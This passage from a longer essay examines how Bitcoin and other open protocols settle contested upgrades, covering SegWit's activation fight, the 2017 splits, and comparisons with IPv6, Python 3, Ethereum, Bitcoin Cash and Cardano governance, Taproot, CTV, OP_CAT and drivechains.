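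Lombrozo and colleagues feared that two separate limits, say 1 MB of ordinary data and 3 MB of witness data, would allow what they called freeloading, though such limits would have been easier to explain. Once a block's ordinary space was full, people could have added up to 3 MB of witness data for almost nothing in fees. Under a single formula, every byte of witness data takes some room from other payments.

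People who wanted bigger blocks saw this as a complicated change that would give them less room than a plain 2 MB limit. The extra room would also appear only as wallets switched to the new format.

### Eight months below 95%

Miners could signal for SegWit from 15 November 2016 under BIP 9. Activation required 95% of blocks to signal, so opponents could prevent it by withholding the signal from just over 5%. According to LearnBitcoin's *BIP 148 (UASF)*, only about 30% of blocks carried the signal in May and early June 2017.

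Many miners said openly that they were holding out for a larger block size limit. In April 2017 Maxwell suggested a hidden motive, telling the mailing list that someone had taken apart a mining chip and found circuits for AsicBoost, a patented shortcut that could save a miner perhaps 20% of its electricity.

A miner's computer hashes a block's header in two chunks, and the last four bytes of the hash that sums up the block's transactions fall into the second chunk. If a miner finds several arrangements of the transactions for which those four bytes match, it can reuse part of the work on the second chunk. Reordering transactions is the way to look for matches that takes the least computation, and it is hard to detect. With SegWit, reordering the transactions changes the witness hash, which changes the miner's own transaction, so the miner has to recalculate much more for each attempt.

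Bitmain, the biggest maker of mining machines, confirmed that its chips could do this but denied ever using it on the real network, and nobody proved that it had. The motive was also weaker than it first appeared. *BIP 141* requires the witness hash only in blocks that contain witness data, so after activation a miner could have kept using the covert shortcut by leaving out SegWit payments and giving up their fees. Many of the same miners had also wanted bigger blocks since 2015, before SegWit existed. If the charge was true, though, the miners' veto was especially hard to negotiate away, because they couldn't say what they would lose and so no one could offer to compensate them.

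### An ultimatum from node owners

In *BIP 148*, the pseudonymous Shaolin Fry (2017) proposed taking the decision away from miners through a user-activated soft fork (UASF), in which node owners would enforce a rule from a set date whatever miners did. From midnight on 1 August 2017, nodes running BIP 148 would reject every block that did not signal for SegWit. If the whole chain signalled, SegWit would pass its 95% test and activate on every node that already had the code. Fry wrote that he hoped miners would respond by activating SegWit before the date.

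The threat relied on every node accepting blocks that signalled, and only some accepting blocks that didn't. Signalling also cost nothing, so miners had every reason to do it if they thought that important exchanges would run BIP 148. They could ignore the threat if they thought that nobody would run it.

If miners had ignored BIP 148 and left its supporters with 10% of the hashrate, the supporters' chain would have produced a block every 100 minutes, or about 1,500 by 15 November, when the signalling period expired. SegWit needed 2,016 blocks to complete a single count, so it could never have activated on that chain.

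In May, *BIP 148 support* (achow101, 2017) proposed adding the rule to Bitcoin Core. Pieter Wuille, who had written most of SegWit, refused. He did not oppose user-activated forks in general, but called this one "unnecessarily risky" and thought it irresponsible to release software that could, by default, strand its users on a minority chain. Dashjr thought the same risk was a reason to include the rule. If the BIP 148 chain ever got ahead, ordinary nodes would switch to it and lose their own recent history, while BIP 148 nodes would never switch the other way. He also argued that if Core adopted the rule, so many people would run it that miners would have to follow, and no split would happen.

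Wuille replied that this held only if miners changed sides, which he did not expect. The maintainer Wladimir van der Laan closed the request after less than 12 hours. People who wanted BIP 148 had to install a modified version of the software.

Some developers preferred a slower plan, *BIP 149* (Fry, 2017), which would start a new attempt to activate SegWit after the first one's deadline in November. Jonas Schnelli, a Core contributor, called it "the sane UASF" in a CoinDesk article republished by Cryptonewz (2017).

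| Plan | What starts it | What happens to blocks that don't signal for SegWit |
|---|---|---|
| *BIP 141*, the original | 1,916 of 2,016 blocks | Nothing |
| *BIP 148* | The date 1 August 2017 | Nodes running it reject them |
| *BIP 149* | A date after November 2017 | Nothing, unless they break SegWit's own rules |
| *BIP 91* | 269 of 336 blocks | Nodes running it reject them |

### Lock-in and the split

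On 23 May 2017, more than 50 companies, including pools with about 80% of the hashrate, set out the last of these plans in the New York Agreement. They agreed to activate SegWit once 80% of miners signalled, then raise the limit on ordinary data to 2 MB by a hard fork within six months. The combined plan was called SegWit2x. Bitcoin Core's developers were not party to the agreement.

James Hilliard, an engineer at a repair firm for Bitmain machines, found a way to carry out the first half of the agreement without restarting SegWit's activation process. Under *BIP 91* (Hilliard, 2017), miners count signals over 336 blocks, a little over two days. Once 269 of those blocks signal support for the proposal, participating miners reject any block that doesn't signal for SegWit. The remaining fifth must then signal for SegWit or lose their income, which raises support to 100% and meets SegWit's original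 threshold. A bare majority of miners could have done the same at any time. The first version of Hilliard's code, *Implement BIP91 Reduced threshold Segwit MASF* (2017), set the threshold at 65%, and he raised it to 80% to match the agreement.

BIP 91 imposed the same requirement as BIP 148. If miners began enforcing it before 1 August, BIP 148 nodes would have no blocks to reject. SegWit's own two-week count could no longer finish in time, and Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Miners Miss the First BIP 148 "Deadline"* reported that the next couple of weeks could be pivotal.

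Signalling for BIP 91 reached its threshold on 20 July, and on 23 July miners began rejecting blocks that did not signal for SegWit. BIP 148 came into force on 1 August without disrupting the nodes running it. Signalling for SegWit reached 95% on 8 August, and SegWit became active on 24 August after the usual two-week wait.

The most determined supporters of bigger blocks didn't wait for it and launched Bitcoin Cash. At 12:20 UTC on 1 August, their software began to follow new rules with an 8 MB limit and no SegWit. The first block under those rules had to be larger than 1 MB, to guarantee a split, and a new signature format stopped anyone from copying a payment from one chain to the other. The new chain had little hashrate at first, so it took about five hours to produce that block. Bitcoin Cash has since had upgrades and splits of its own.

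### The fork that never came

The second half of the New York Agreement was due at block 494,784, in the middle of November. Its supporters still had most of the hashrate and many of the largest exchanges and wallet companies. Bitcoin Core refused to take part, and thousands of people ran nodes that would reject the bigger blocks. On the exchange Bitfinex, where traders could buy coins for either chain before the split, a SegWit2x coin traded at less than a quarter of the price of a coin on the existing chain.

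On 8 November the plan's leaders called it off, writing that they had not built enough consensus. A few people left the software running, but a bug stopped it just short of the planned fork.

### Who decided

Notland and colleagues conclude that miners decide whether permanent changes are made. SegWit fits this conclusion because it stalled for eight months, then passed within weeks once miners had agreed to force each other to signal. SegWit2x fits badly, since most of the same miners had promised to support it but gave up before producing a block. Notland and colleagues allow for this by adding that miners depend on users to give their coins value. That is true, but it reduces the theory to little more than the claim that miners decide when users let them.

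Supporters of BIP 148 credit users, saying that pools signalled to avoid its activation, an account Cryptonewz reported at the time. The dates fit, since miners acted 12 days before the deadline after ignoring SegWit all winter. But the pools had also promised in May to activate SegWit at an 80% threshold, and the software for doing so wasn't ready until July. CoinDesk also reported that BIP 148 had never won widespread endorsement. Miners probably accepted SegWit because of the May agreement and hurried because of the deadline. *Quantifying Bitcoin Network Resilience Through Critical Scenario Discovery* (2026) uses simulation to examine whether miners or economic nodes hold the decisive power in such contests.

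"Users and businesses" is also too broad a description of the winners. The largest businesses had signed the New York Agreement, and they got only half of what they had agreed to. The opposition to SegWit2x came from holders, traders and people who ran their own nodes. Nobody knows how many there were, and the clearest measure of their strength is the futures price, which reflects how much money was behind them, not how many people.

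De Filippi and Loveluck wrote in 2016, before the dispute was settled, that power in Bitcoin lay with a small technical elite whose political choices were taken for engineering decisions. Their account fits the failure of every proposal that Bitcoin Core rejected, from XT to SegWit2x, and the success of only SegWit, Core's own design. It fits less well with the winter of 2016, when the same elite had finished, released and recommended SegWit but could not get it activated. SegWit was eventually activated through a miners' plan from outside the project, under a deadline that SegWit's main author had advised against. The elite was also divided, and Andresen, its former leader, argued unsuccessfully for larger blocks for two years.

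De Filippi and Loveluck recognised that users and miners could refuse to run new code, and called this a kind of veto. They proposed a more democratic body to decide such questions openly. Bitcoin has never had such a body, and the developers have mostly continued to deny that the decision is theirs. "We do not determine the consensus," van der Laan wrote when he closed the request for BIP 148.

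## How other open protocols settle contested upgrades

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the standards that computers use to exchange data over the internet. Like Bitcoin's developers, it has no formal membership and can't make anyone adopt its work. But the people who write its standards do determine the consensus, at least on paper, and the IETF has people with the authority to end an argument.

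### Answering objections instead of counting them

The IETF's motto, from a 1992 talk by the engineer Dave Clark, is "rough consensus and running code". Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains how rough consensus should work. When someone objects to a design, the working group's chair asks why, and the group either changes the design or explains why the problem isn't worth fixing. Once the group has honestly considered the objection, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector still disagrees, and the objector can appeal.

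Working groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) give little weight to how many people support a proposal. If a hundred people support a protocol and five warn that it will congest the network, there is no consensus until someone answers the five. If someone whose objection has already been answered recruits a hundred colleagues to repeat it, the chair can still go ahead. Groups sometimes hum for or against a proposal to find out where to start the discussion. They avoid a show of hands because it would suggest a vote, and they can't hold a proper vote because they have no defined membership.

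BIP 3, the rulebook for Bitcoin proposals, has a similar test for changes to its own procedures. But for changes to the consensus rules, nobody in Bitcoin has the authority to rule that the developers have answered an objection or to hear appeals.

Resnick also warns against "horse-trading", in which two sides drop their objections to each other's proposals and leave both sets of problems unsolved. The Hong Kong and New York agreements, which paired SegWit with a larger block size limit, were trades of this kind. A chair could have refused to accept them as consensus, but could not have made miners signal for SegWit.

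### IPv6 and Python 3

The internet's older addressing system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for every phone and laptop to have its own. *Internet Protocol, Version 6 (IPv6) Specification* (Deering and Hinden, 1995) described a replacement with far more, and *RFC 2460* (Deering and Hinden, 1998) revised it. More than 27 years after that revision, on 28 March 2026, the share of Google's users connecting over IPv6 passed 50% for the first time, according to *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026).

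Other measures are lower. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), from APNIC, the internet address registry for Asia and the Pacific, gives a worldwide figure of 42% after weighting each country by its number of internet users. Neither figure is a share of traffic. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, pointed to a Seattle exchange where IPv6 carried only about 10% of the data. That probably understates IPv6 use, because networks deliver many popular videos from their own stored copies, which never cross an exchange.

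Internet providers delayed adopting IPv6 because they wanted a return on their IPv4 equipment and could stretch the supply of addresses by having many customers share one. Disagreement over the design had little to do with it. Newer networks, such as Reliance Jio's mobile network in India, had no old equipment and adopted IPv6 early. APNIC argues that the slow pace is not a failure, because each provider weighed its own costs. That defence is fair for a change that could wait, but 27 years would be far too long for an urgent security repair.

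The programming language Python had a recognised leader, Guido van Rossum, but its upgrade from Python 2 to Python 3 still took 14 years. Python 2 used the same data type for text and for raw data, so a program that mixed text from different languages could corrupt it without warning. Van Rossum and his colleagues began work on Python 3 in 2006 to fix this and other faults, but the new version could not run much of the existing code. Coghlan (2012), one of the language's main developers, defends the change in *Python 3 Q & A* but concedes that it helped future users more obviously than current ones. Developers of shared libraries did much of the work and often gained little. They were in the same position as the 70 members in Arruñada and Garicano's model, who lose from an upgrade that helps the whole network.

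According to *Sunsetting Python 2*, Python's developers announced in 2008 that they would stop supporting Python 2 in 2015, but extended the date to 2020 because many users hadn't moved by 2014. The release schedule, *PEP 373* (Peterson, 2008), rules out any Python 2.8. In surveys by the software company JetBrains, Python 2's share fell from 47% to 3% in the five years to 2021. A different JetBrains survey, *Python Developers Survey 2024 Results*, still found 4% using it.

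The Python 2 deadline worked partly because other people enforced it. *Python 2.7.18, the end of an era*, which announced the last release, credits library maintainers who committed to Python 3 and Linux distributors who removed Python 2 from their collections. Bitcoin Core also stops supporting old versions, but this puts less pressure on users because soft forks let old nodes keep working.

### Why a ledger is different

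While these changes spread, a website could accept visitors over both IPv4 and IPv6, and a computer could run both Python 2 and Python 3. People who switched late slowed everyone else down, but they didn't put anyone's data in doubt.

If Ana and Ben follow different ledger rules, they can end up with different ledgers, and Ana's payment may appear in hers but not in his. This makes the gradual, uneven adoption that eventually worked for IPv6 dangerous in a contested hard fork.

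This obstacle comes from having a shared ledger without an owner, so Bitcoin's rivals face it too.

### Ethereum and the DAO

Ethereum, launched in 2015, is a blockchain that records payments in its currency, ether, and also runs programs. In 2016 investors put about 12 million ether into the DAO, an investment fund run by one of these programs. The program paid out money before recording the withdrawal, so a user could withdraw the same money repeatedly. On 17 June an attacker used this flaw to move about 3.6 million ether into a copy of the fund. The fund's rules prevented anyone from withdrawing that ether for several weeks.

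The developers first considered a soft fork that would freeze the money, and Szilágyi (2016) asked the community for its view in *DAO Wars*. They dropped the plan after researchers found that attackers could use the new rule to make miners do heavy computations without paying for them.

That left a hard fork, which Wilcke (2016) set out on 15 July in *To fork or not to fork*. At block 1,920,000, nodes would transfer the fund's ether to a new program, which would refund investors at 1 ether per 100 DAO tokens. Carbonvote, an informal poll weighted by each voter's ether holdings, would decide whether Geth, the main node software, supported the fork by default. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) reports that over 85% of votes favoured the fork. Geth's users could still change the setting, but anyone who left it alone counted in practice as a supporter. Dashjr had complained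 of the same effect in 2012 with Bitcoin's default signal for P2SH.

The fork took place on 20 July, and about 85% of miners followed it, according to *Hard Fork Completed*, an announcement by Ethereum's best-known founder (Buterin, 2016). The episode had lasted 33 days. The fork changed no rule of the protocol and only moved balances from one set of accounts to another (Detrio, 2017, *EIP-779*), so it was closer to a court order than to an upgrade.

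Opponents objected for that reason and kept the original chain going as Ethereum Classic. The Ethereum Classic Declaration of Independence promised a blockchain "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". Fortune (2016) reported that Ethereum's developers had lobbied for the fork, and several of them, including Buterin, had also been the fund's curators.

Holders now had both currencies. A payment signed for one chain was also valid on the other, so someone who sent 10 ether to an exchange could lose 10 of the rival coin as well. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) told users how to separate the two currencies and said the Ethereum Foundation, which paid many of the developers, would support the new chain. The smaller chain was also less secure. Attackers rewrote its recent history in 2019 and 2020, and Kiayias and Lazos cite it as an example of how a split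 can lead to attacks by a majority of miners.

Critics also feared that one rescue would lead to more, but so far it hasn't. In 2018 Ethereum's users rejected a proposal to release about 514,000 ether that another faulty program had frozen.

### Upgrades by routine

Hard forks became Ethereum's normal way to upgrade. In the autumn of 2016, attackers slowed the network by flooding it with operations priced far below the work they caused. On 13 October, the Ethereum Foundation (2016) announced a fork to raise those prices. The fork activated five days later, at block 2,463,000 (Beregszaszi, 2017, *EIP-608*).

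The teams that write Ethereum's node programs meet on regular public calls to choose the changes in each planned upgrade. The Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-1679*, the specification for a 2019 upgrade, says that the developers settled the upgrade's contents on one of these calls. Exchanges and node owners then install the new software before a set block. They can refuse, but they can't keep the network as it was if everyone else upgrades. Ethereum made two such upgrades in 2025, Pectra in May and Fusaka in December.

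For its first seven years, Ethereum also had a device that made doing nothing expensive. Its software continually adjusted how hard miners had to work, aiming for a block about every 15 seconds. From September 2015 the formula included an extra term, known as the difficulty bomb:

2^(⌊block number ÷ 100,000⌋ − 2).

The software added this amount to the difficulty at every block. The amount was negligible at first, but it doubled every 100,000 blocks, or roughly every 17 days at normal speed. By autumn 2017 it had lengthened the gap between blocks to about 30 seconds, and without a hard fork the network would have slowed almost to a halt. Byzantium, the October 2017 upgrade specified in *EIP-609* (Beregszaszi, 2017), postponed the bomb along with its other changes.

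People who opposed an upgrade therefore couldn't keep their old software. They had to write and agree on a hard fork of their own, as Ethereum Classic did to remove the difficulty bomb. This weakens what Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia, because everyone knows that everyone else will have to change their software too. But it doesn't help people choose the right change. The developers postponed the bomb six times, sometimes in upgrades that did nothing else. Whoever wrote a postponement could attach other changes to it.

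The bomb was mainly meant to make miners go along with the move to proof of stake, in which people who lock up ether produce the blocks instead of miners. Ethereum's routine has made moderate changes frequent, but this one, its largest, was slow. Developers had hoped to switch within a couple of years of the launch, but didn't do so until September 2022. They first ran the new system beside the old one for 21 months, which gave them some of the safety that IPv6 had. A few miners split off to continue the old system, but their chain attracted little use, partly because the companies behind the largest dollar-backed tokens had said they would honour those tokens only on the new chain.

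### Bitcoin Cash after the split

Bitcoin Cash offers the closest comparison because it kept most of Bitcoin's design but changed how people upgrade it. Its developers planned a hard fork every May and November. Its main software, Bitcoin ABC, had a small equivalent of Ethereum's difficulty bomb. If an owner didn't update a node before the next planned fork, the node switched to a different signature format and dropped off the network.

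The schedule produced two splits in three years. In November 2018 Bitcoin ABC planned a new way of ordering transactions and a new instruction for checking signatures on outside data. A group around the entrepreneur Craig Wright opposed both changes and proposed a 128 MB block size limit instead. Both sides released software for the same date. For several days they mined at a loss to outpace each other, then settled for separate currencies, with Wright's side becoming Bitcoin SV. The fixed date forced people to choose between proposals that might both have stalled in Bitcoin, where the default is no change.

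Bitcoin Cash split in November 2020 over a funding proposal. Amaury Séchet, who led Bitcoin ABC, wanted 8% of each block's subsidy, then half a coin, to pay for development, which would have directly addressed the free-rider problem. Opponents saw this as a tax payable to an address Séchet had chosen. Nearly all miners moved to rival software, Bitcoin Cash Node, and Séchet's chain became a separate currency, now called eCash. Although the network had frequent hard forks, its users could still refuse one from its leading developer.

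Bitcoin Cash has since upgraded once a year, in May, after settling each upgrade's contents the previous November. In 2024 it adopted a block size limit that rises with demand. It solved the problem of changing the limit but has not attracted the payments that were supposed to need the space. Its blocks have usually been well under 1 MB, and its coins have remained worth far less than bitcoin.

### Voting on the chain

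Cardano, a blockchain launched in 2017, replaced informal agreement with binding votes. Until September 2024, three founding organisations effectively controlled its upgrades. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (Talmon and Elem, 2026) is the fullest account of the new system. Talmon works partly for IOG, the company that developed Cardano.

A hard fork goes through these steps:

1. Someone submits the proposal with a deposit of 100,000 ada, Cardano's currency. This was worth about $16,000 in July 2026, and the proposer gets it back when the vote ends.
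2. Delegates vote with the ada that holders have assigned to them. At least 60% must approve, and active delegates who don't vote count as opposed.
3. The operators who produce blocks vote in proportion to the ada behind them. At least 51% must approve.
4. More than two-thirds of a constitutional committee must approve, which meant five of seven members on the first committee.
5. Enough operators must install the new software. The requirement was 70% for the fork of September 2024 and 85% by ada for the fork of January 2025. If too few upgrade, the fork doesn't happen.

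The last step matters most for the comparison with Bitcoin, because a vote can settle how much support a change has but can't install the software. The 85% requirement isn't far below the 95% threshold that delayed SegWit, and Talmon and Elem acknowledge that a minority of operators could block upgrades indefinitely.

Turnout is low as well. In March 2026 holders had assigned only 15.7% of the circulating ada to active delegates, so votes representing 9.4% of the circulating supply could meet the 60% threshold. The ten largest delegates held 48.7% of the voting power, enough to block any hard fork, and the top twenty held 63.6%, enough to approve one on the delegates' side. About twenty operators controlled 51% of the ada used to produce blocks. A few dozen people or companies could therefore pass a hard fork that most holders had never considered. Holders can reassign their ada to another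 delegate for the usual transaction fee, but this only helps if they follow how their delegates vote.

### What faster change has cost

| System | Who decides | What a dissenter can do | Typical time to a change | Lasting splits | Where power concentrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Chairs declare rough consensus and a steering group approves the standard; each network adopts it or not | Appeal, or keep the old standard | Years to write; decades for IPv6 to spread | None needed, as versions coexist | Chairs, expert engineers, large networks |
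| Python | Its founder; since 2019 an elected council | Keep the old version without support | 14 years for Python 3 | None needed, as versions coexist | Core developers, library maintainers |
| Ethereum | Developers on public calls, then node owners | Continue the old chain | About a year; days in an emergency | 2016 and 2022 | Node software teams, the Foundation, large staking firms |
| Bitcoin Cash | Software teams, then miners and businesses | Run rival software | Up to a year | 2018 and 2020 | A few software teams and pools |
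| Cardano | Delegates, operators and a committee | Vote no, switch delegate, refuse to upgrade | About a month to vote, plus writing and installing software | None | Top delegates and operators |
| Bitcoin | No formal body | Refuse to upgrade, or start a new chain | 20 months from proposal to activation for SegWit | 2017 | Maintainers, pools, exchanges |

The clearest case of capture is Steem, a blockchain for social media whose coin holders elect its block producers. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company that owned a large share of the coins, and the producers froze those coins. Three exchanges then used their customers' deposits to vote the producers out. The losing side copied the ledger, left out Sun's coins and started a new chain, Hive. Kiayias and Lazos describe the general weakness that exchanges may hold votes belonging to other people. Bitcoin's exchanges hold even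 more of other people's money, but they can't use it this way because Bitcoin has no coin vote.

Voters can also borrow the tokens they vote with. Kiayias and Lazos describe an attacker on Beanstalk, a financial application on Ethereum, who took out an instant loan of enough tokens to win a vote and immediately carried out a malicious proposal. Cardano guards against this by counting voters' ada holdings as of the start of each five-day period.

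Most evidence on turnout comes from applications like Beanstalk, where less is at stake than in the rules of a whole blockchain. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) found that in the median organisation, recent votes drew about 4.3% of the token supply. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 of the richest organisations. In 32 of the 36 that make voters register, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. They blame the rules as well as apathy, since requirements to register or lock up tokens exclude many legitimate holders. Cardano's 15.7% is higher than these figures suggest, but it measures ada assigned to delegates, which many holders may assign once and forget.

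Frequent upgrades create more chances for mistakes. In January 2019, less than two days before an Ethereum hard fork called Constantinople, a security firm found that one of the fork's changes could expose some programs to the kind of attack that had emptied the DAO. The developers postponed the fork and removed the change, as the Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-1716* specifies. Earlier, in November 2016, a bug made two of Ethereum's node programs disagree, which split the chain for a few hours. Slow change doesn't always prevent such splits, and Bitcoin split by accident in 2013. Cardano has a careful voting system, but a malformed transaction still split its chain for most of a day in November 2025.

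### Which obstacles are Bitcoin's own

Decentralisation means that none of these systems can make an independent business install software, and that any ledger can split. Bitcoin's developers and users added further obstacles by avoiding hard forks, setting no regular dates for upgrades, recognising nobody with the authority to end a dispute, and asking for 95% of miners to signal support. Ethereum and Bitcoin Cash have done without any of these four restrictions and are still running.

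Ethereum's routine upgrades have also changed the supply of ether, and many Bitcoin holders would object to that. The upgrade that postponed the difficulty bomb in 2017 also cut the reward for each block from 5 ether to 3. Another cut it to 2 in 2019, and since 2021 the network has destroyed part of every fee. Most ether holders welcomed these changes, which made their coins scarcer. But someone who bought bitcoin for its fixed supply would rather not depend on future developers also preferring scarcity.

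Bitcoin could in principle adopt a regular upgrade schedule without hard forks, for example by offering a package of soft forks every two years, but somebody would still have to choose what went into each package. Ethereum, Bitcoin Cash and Cardano all started with a founder, company or lead developer whom most participants trusted to make such choices, and all three loosened that control later. Bitcoin had such a person until the end of 2010. It would now have to create the role among people who have spent years denying that anyone should have it.

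## Taproot and the proposals that stalled, 2018 to 2026

Bitcoin's users have activated one soft fork since SegWit, Taproot, which took almost four years even though hardly anyone opposed it. Several more ambitious proposals have stalled. A set of bug fixes that most developers support has also stalled so far.

### What Taproot does

Suppose Ana and Ben share some savings. Normally both must sign to spend them, but if Ben disappears, Ana can take the money alone after a year. Under SegWit, they had to put both conditions into one script and reveal all of it when they spent the money, so anyone reading the ledger could see the arrangement. Even a plain two-signature script took up about 220 bytes of witness data.

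Taproot lets Ana and Ben lock the money with a key that looks like one person's. It uses Schnorr signatures, which let people combine their keys. Using a suitable protocol, Ana and Ben merge their public keys into one key, P, and jointly produce a single 64-byte signature for it.

Taproot also hides the other conditions inside the key. Ana's wallet arranges them as branches of a Merkle tree, a structure that reduces any number of items to a single hash, m. The key in the output is then

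Q = P + H(P, m) × G,

where H is a hash function and G is a fixed point that Bitcoin's signature system uses to turn secret keys into public ones. If Ana and Ben both sign, they sign for Q, and nobody learns that other conditions existed. If Ben has disappeared, Ana reveals P, her own branch and the few hashes that connect it to m, and nodes check that these produce Q. If there were eight branches, she would reveal one branch and three 32-byte hashes.

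Gregory Maxwell proposed Taproot on the developers' mailing list in January 2018. Pieter Wuille circulated draft specifications in May 2019, which became BIPs 340, 341 and 342 in January 2020, and Bitcoin Core merged the code that October. Only the activation conditions remained unsettled, but Taproot took another 13 months to take effect.

### Speedy Trial

The developers were considering BIP 8, which Bitcoin Optech's *Soft fork activation* describes as a general form of the ultimatum that node owners gave miners in 2017. Miners signal much as they do under BIP 9, but each node has a setting called LockinOnTimeout, or LOT. A node with LOT set to true rejects any block that doesn't signal in the last period before the deadline, while a node with it set to false lets the activation attempt fail.

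People who wanted LOT set to true argued that miners had used SegWit's threshold as a veto, and would signal in time if they knew they had no choice. Their opponents pointed out that pools with about 90% of the hashrate had already said they supported Taproot, so threatening them would needlessly risk a split and make it look as if developers were dictating the rules. Almost nobody on either side objected to Taproot itself, but both sides cared about the precedent its activation would set.

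In March 2021 David Harding and Russell O'Connor, who had found the fault in OP_EVAL a decade earlier, proposed a compromise called Speedy Trial. Miners would have about three months, from May to August, to signal support in 90% of the blocks in any one count, or 1,815 of 2,016. Blocking a count would take 202 blocks without the signal, instead of the 101 needed under SegWit's 95% rule. If signalling failed, everybody would know quickly and could resume the argument. If it succeeded, nodes would wait until November to enforce the rule, giving their owners time to upgrade.

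The first two counts fell short. The third passed the threshold on 12 June, and Taproot activated at block 709,632 on 14 November 2021. Some supporters of LOT=true had released their own software, which would have forced miners to signal in late 2022, but they never needed it. Nobody had to decide whether nodes should overrule miners, so that question was still open when the next proposal came.

### CHECKTEMPLATEVERIFY

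An output's conditions normally control who can spend the money but not where it goes. A covenant is a rule that also restricts the destination. CHECKTEMPLATEVERIFY (CTV, or BIP 119), by the developer Jeremy Rubin, is one of the simplest designs. The output contains a hash of the transaction that must spend it, which fixes the recipients and amounts in advance.

Ana could use this to build a vault. Money leaving the vault would have to wait in an intermediate output for a week before she could spend it with the key on her phone. If a thief stole the phone and started a withdrawal, she could send the money to a backup address during that week. When fees were high, an exchange could also use CTV to commit to 1,000 withdrawals with one small output and send the individual payments later. It would not be able to cancel them once it had committed.

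In April 2022 Rubin announced he would release software to activate CTV by Speedy Trial, with signalling to start in May. He defended the plan in *7 Theses on a next step for BIP-119* and invited anyone who disagreed to persuade the community not to run the software. The developer Michael Folkson proposed software that would reject blocks if CTV activated. Rubin dropped the plan within weeks and later stepped back from Bitcoin.

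Most of the objections weren't about faults in the code. Honolulu BitDevs' *OP_CTV* lists the supporters' case, including a 5.5-bitcoin bug bounty that had been open for five months. In its account, the strongest technical objection was that Bitcoin should adopt a more capable kind of covenant if it adopts covenants at all. Other critics feared that governments would make exchanges pay out coins that could move only to approved addresses. CTV is poorly suited to this because its user has to write out every permitted transaction in advance. Governments could also already require their own signature on every payment without CTV. The complaint about procedure was stronger. Speedy Trial had suited a change that almost everyone wanted, but it gave opponents of a disputed change only about three months to organise.

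That September, Anthony Towns wrote in an exchange with Corallo and Folkson that the question of how to get a soft fork from concept to deployment "doesn't really have a good answer today". Two years after the dispute, supporters of new features still didn't know what Bitcoin Core's maintainers required. In *On consensus changes in bitcoin 2024* (2024), Ryan Breen asked the maintainers to state their criteria and mentioned a rumour that they wanted new features activated outside Core first. *LNHANCE a soft-fork package*, which presents a rival package, calls offering code to Core "a dead end".

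In June 2025, 66 people, many of them developers of Bitcoin applications, signed an open letter asking Core's contributors to prioritise CTV and a companion instruction, CHECKSIGFROMSTACK, within six months. The companion lets a script check a signature on any piece of data, and the two together would simplify the Lightning Network. CTV code that ran only on private test networks was already available for review in jamesob's *BIP-119 (OP_CHECKTEMPLATEVERIFY) (regtest only)* (2025). Some Core contributors resented being given a deadline when their main job was to keep the existing network stable. One supporter who had spoken to signatories said most had signed because they had no idea what else to do.

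The letter led to more designs. *A Taproot-native (re-)bindable transaction bundle proposal* replaced CTV with a simpler instruction, OP_TEMPLATEHASH, for use only with Taproot. LNHANCE has four instructions, including CTV, all listed as drafts in Spark's *LNHANCE*. LNHANCE's supporters accept the OP_TEMPLATEHASH bundle as "a viable alternative". The designers therefore largely agree on what they want and could accept each other's versions, but they have no way to choose one, much as in the P2SH dispute of 2012.

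Some of CTV's supporters have gone ahead without Core. According to *op_ctv still has no technical objections* (2025), a meeting that December favoured a long signalling window and a high threshold. The *BIP 119 CTV activation client* lets miners signal from 30 March 2026 to 30 March 2027, again with a threshold of 1,815 blocks. CTV could activate in May 2027 at the earliest. Basis Desk's *Bitcoin BIP-54 Consensus Cleanup Soft Fork Plan* (2026) reported in November that CTV still faced resistance.

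### OP_CAT

OP_CAT, which joins two pieces of data end to end, was among the instructions that Nakamoto disabled in 2010. A script could use it to double a piece of data repeatedly, and 40 doublings turn one byte into a terabyte. BIP 347, by Ethan Heilman and Armin Sabouri, would restore it in Taproot scripts. These limit each piece of data to 520 bytes, so the tenth doubling of a single byte would fail.

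With this small instruction, a script could assemble the parts of the transaction spending its coins, hash them and check the result against a signature, which amounts to a covenant. It could also check Merkle proofs, which would help connect Bitcoin to other blockchains, and verify some kinds of post-quantum signature.

Critics object to this flexibility because nobody can predict what people would build with it. If someone built an automated exchange, miners could profit by reordering its trades. Large pools could afford better software for this and might drive out small ones. That risk is speculative for Bitcoin, but miners and block producers on Ethereum have made large sums this way. OP_CAT has run on a public test network since 2024, but Bitcoin Core has not adopted it, and in November 2026 it still faced the same resistance as CTV.

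### Drivechains and the eCash fork

Paul Sztorc, who runs the company LayerTwo Labs, wants to make most such arguments unnecessary. His proposal, drivechains (BIPs 300 and 301), would let people move bitcoins to and from sidechains, which are separate blockchains with their own rules. Somebody who wanted covenants or huge blocks could offer them on a sidechain without asking everyone else to agree.

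Bitcoin's miners could also collect the sidechains' fees. In Drivechain's *TABConf 2024 speech* (2024), Sztorc estimated that these fees could eventually reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Even $100 billion would be about 1,600 times what miners were earning from fees in November 2026, and there is little sign of that much demand.

Bitcoin's nodes would not check what happened on a sidechain, so miners would vote on withdrawals. The miner of each block could raise or lower the score of a bundle of withdrawals by one, and the bundle would need a score of 13,150 within 26,300 blocks, or about six months. The main objection is that a majority of miners could approve a false bundle and take all the sidechain users' coins. Supporters reply that the slow vote would give people months to notice, and that miners who stole the coins would lose future fees.

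Ori Newman found a weakness in the other direction, as Bitcoin Optech (2026) reported in November. Suppose miners with 74% of the hashrate always vote for an honest bundle and one with 26% always votes against everything. The expected score is

(0.74 − 0.26) × 26,300 = 12,624,

which is too low, so the hostile miner can block withdrawals indefinitely. If the rules allowed only votes in favour, 51% would almost certainly be enough to approve an honest bundle, but also to approve a theft. The present rule makes theft harder by letting a much smaller group freeze the money.

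Bitcoin Core has never merged drivechains. Sztorc has also promoted the "Core Untouched Soft Fork", in which miners enforce new rules with a separate program and leave Bitcoin Core unchanged. This would avoid the maintainers' veto, but miners would still have to agree.

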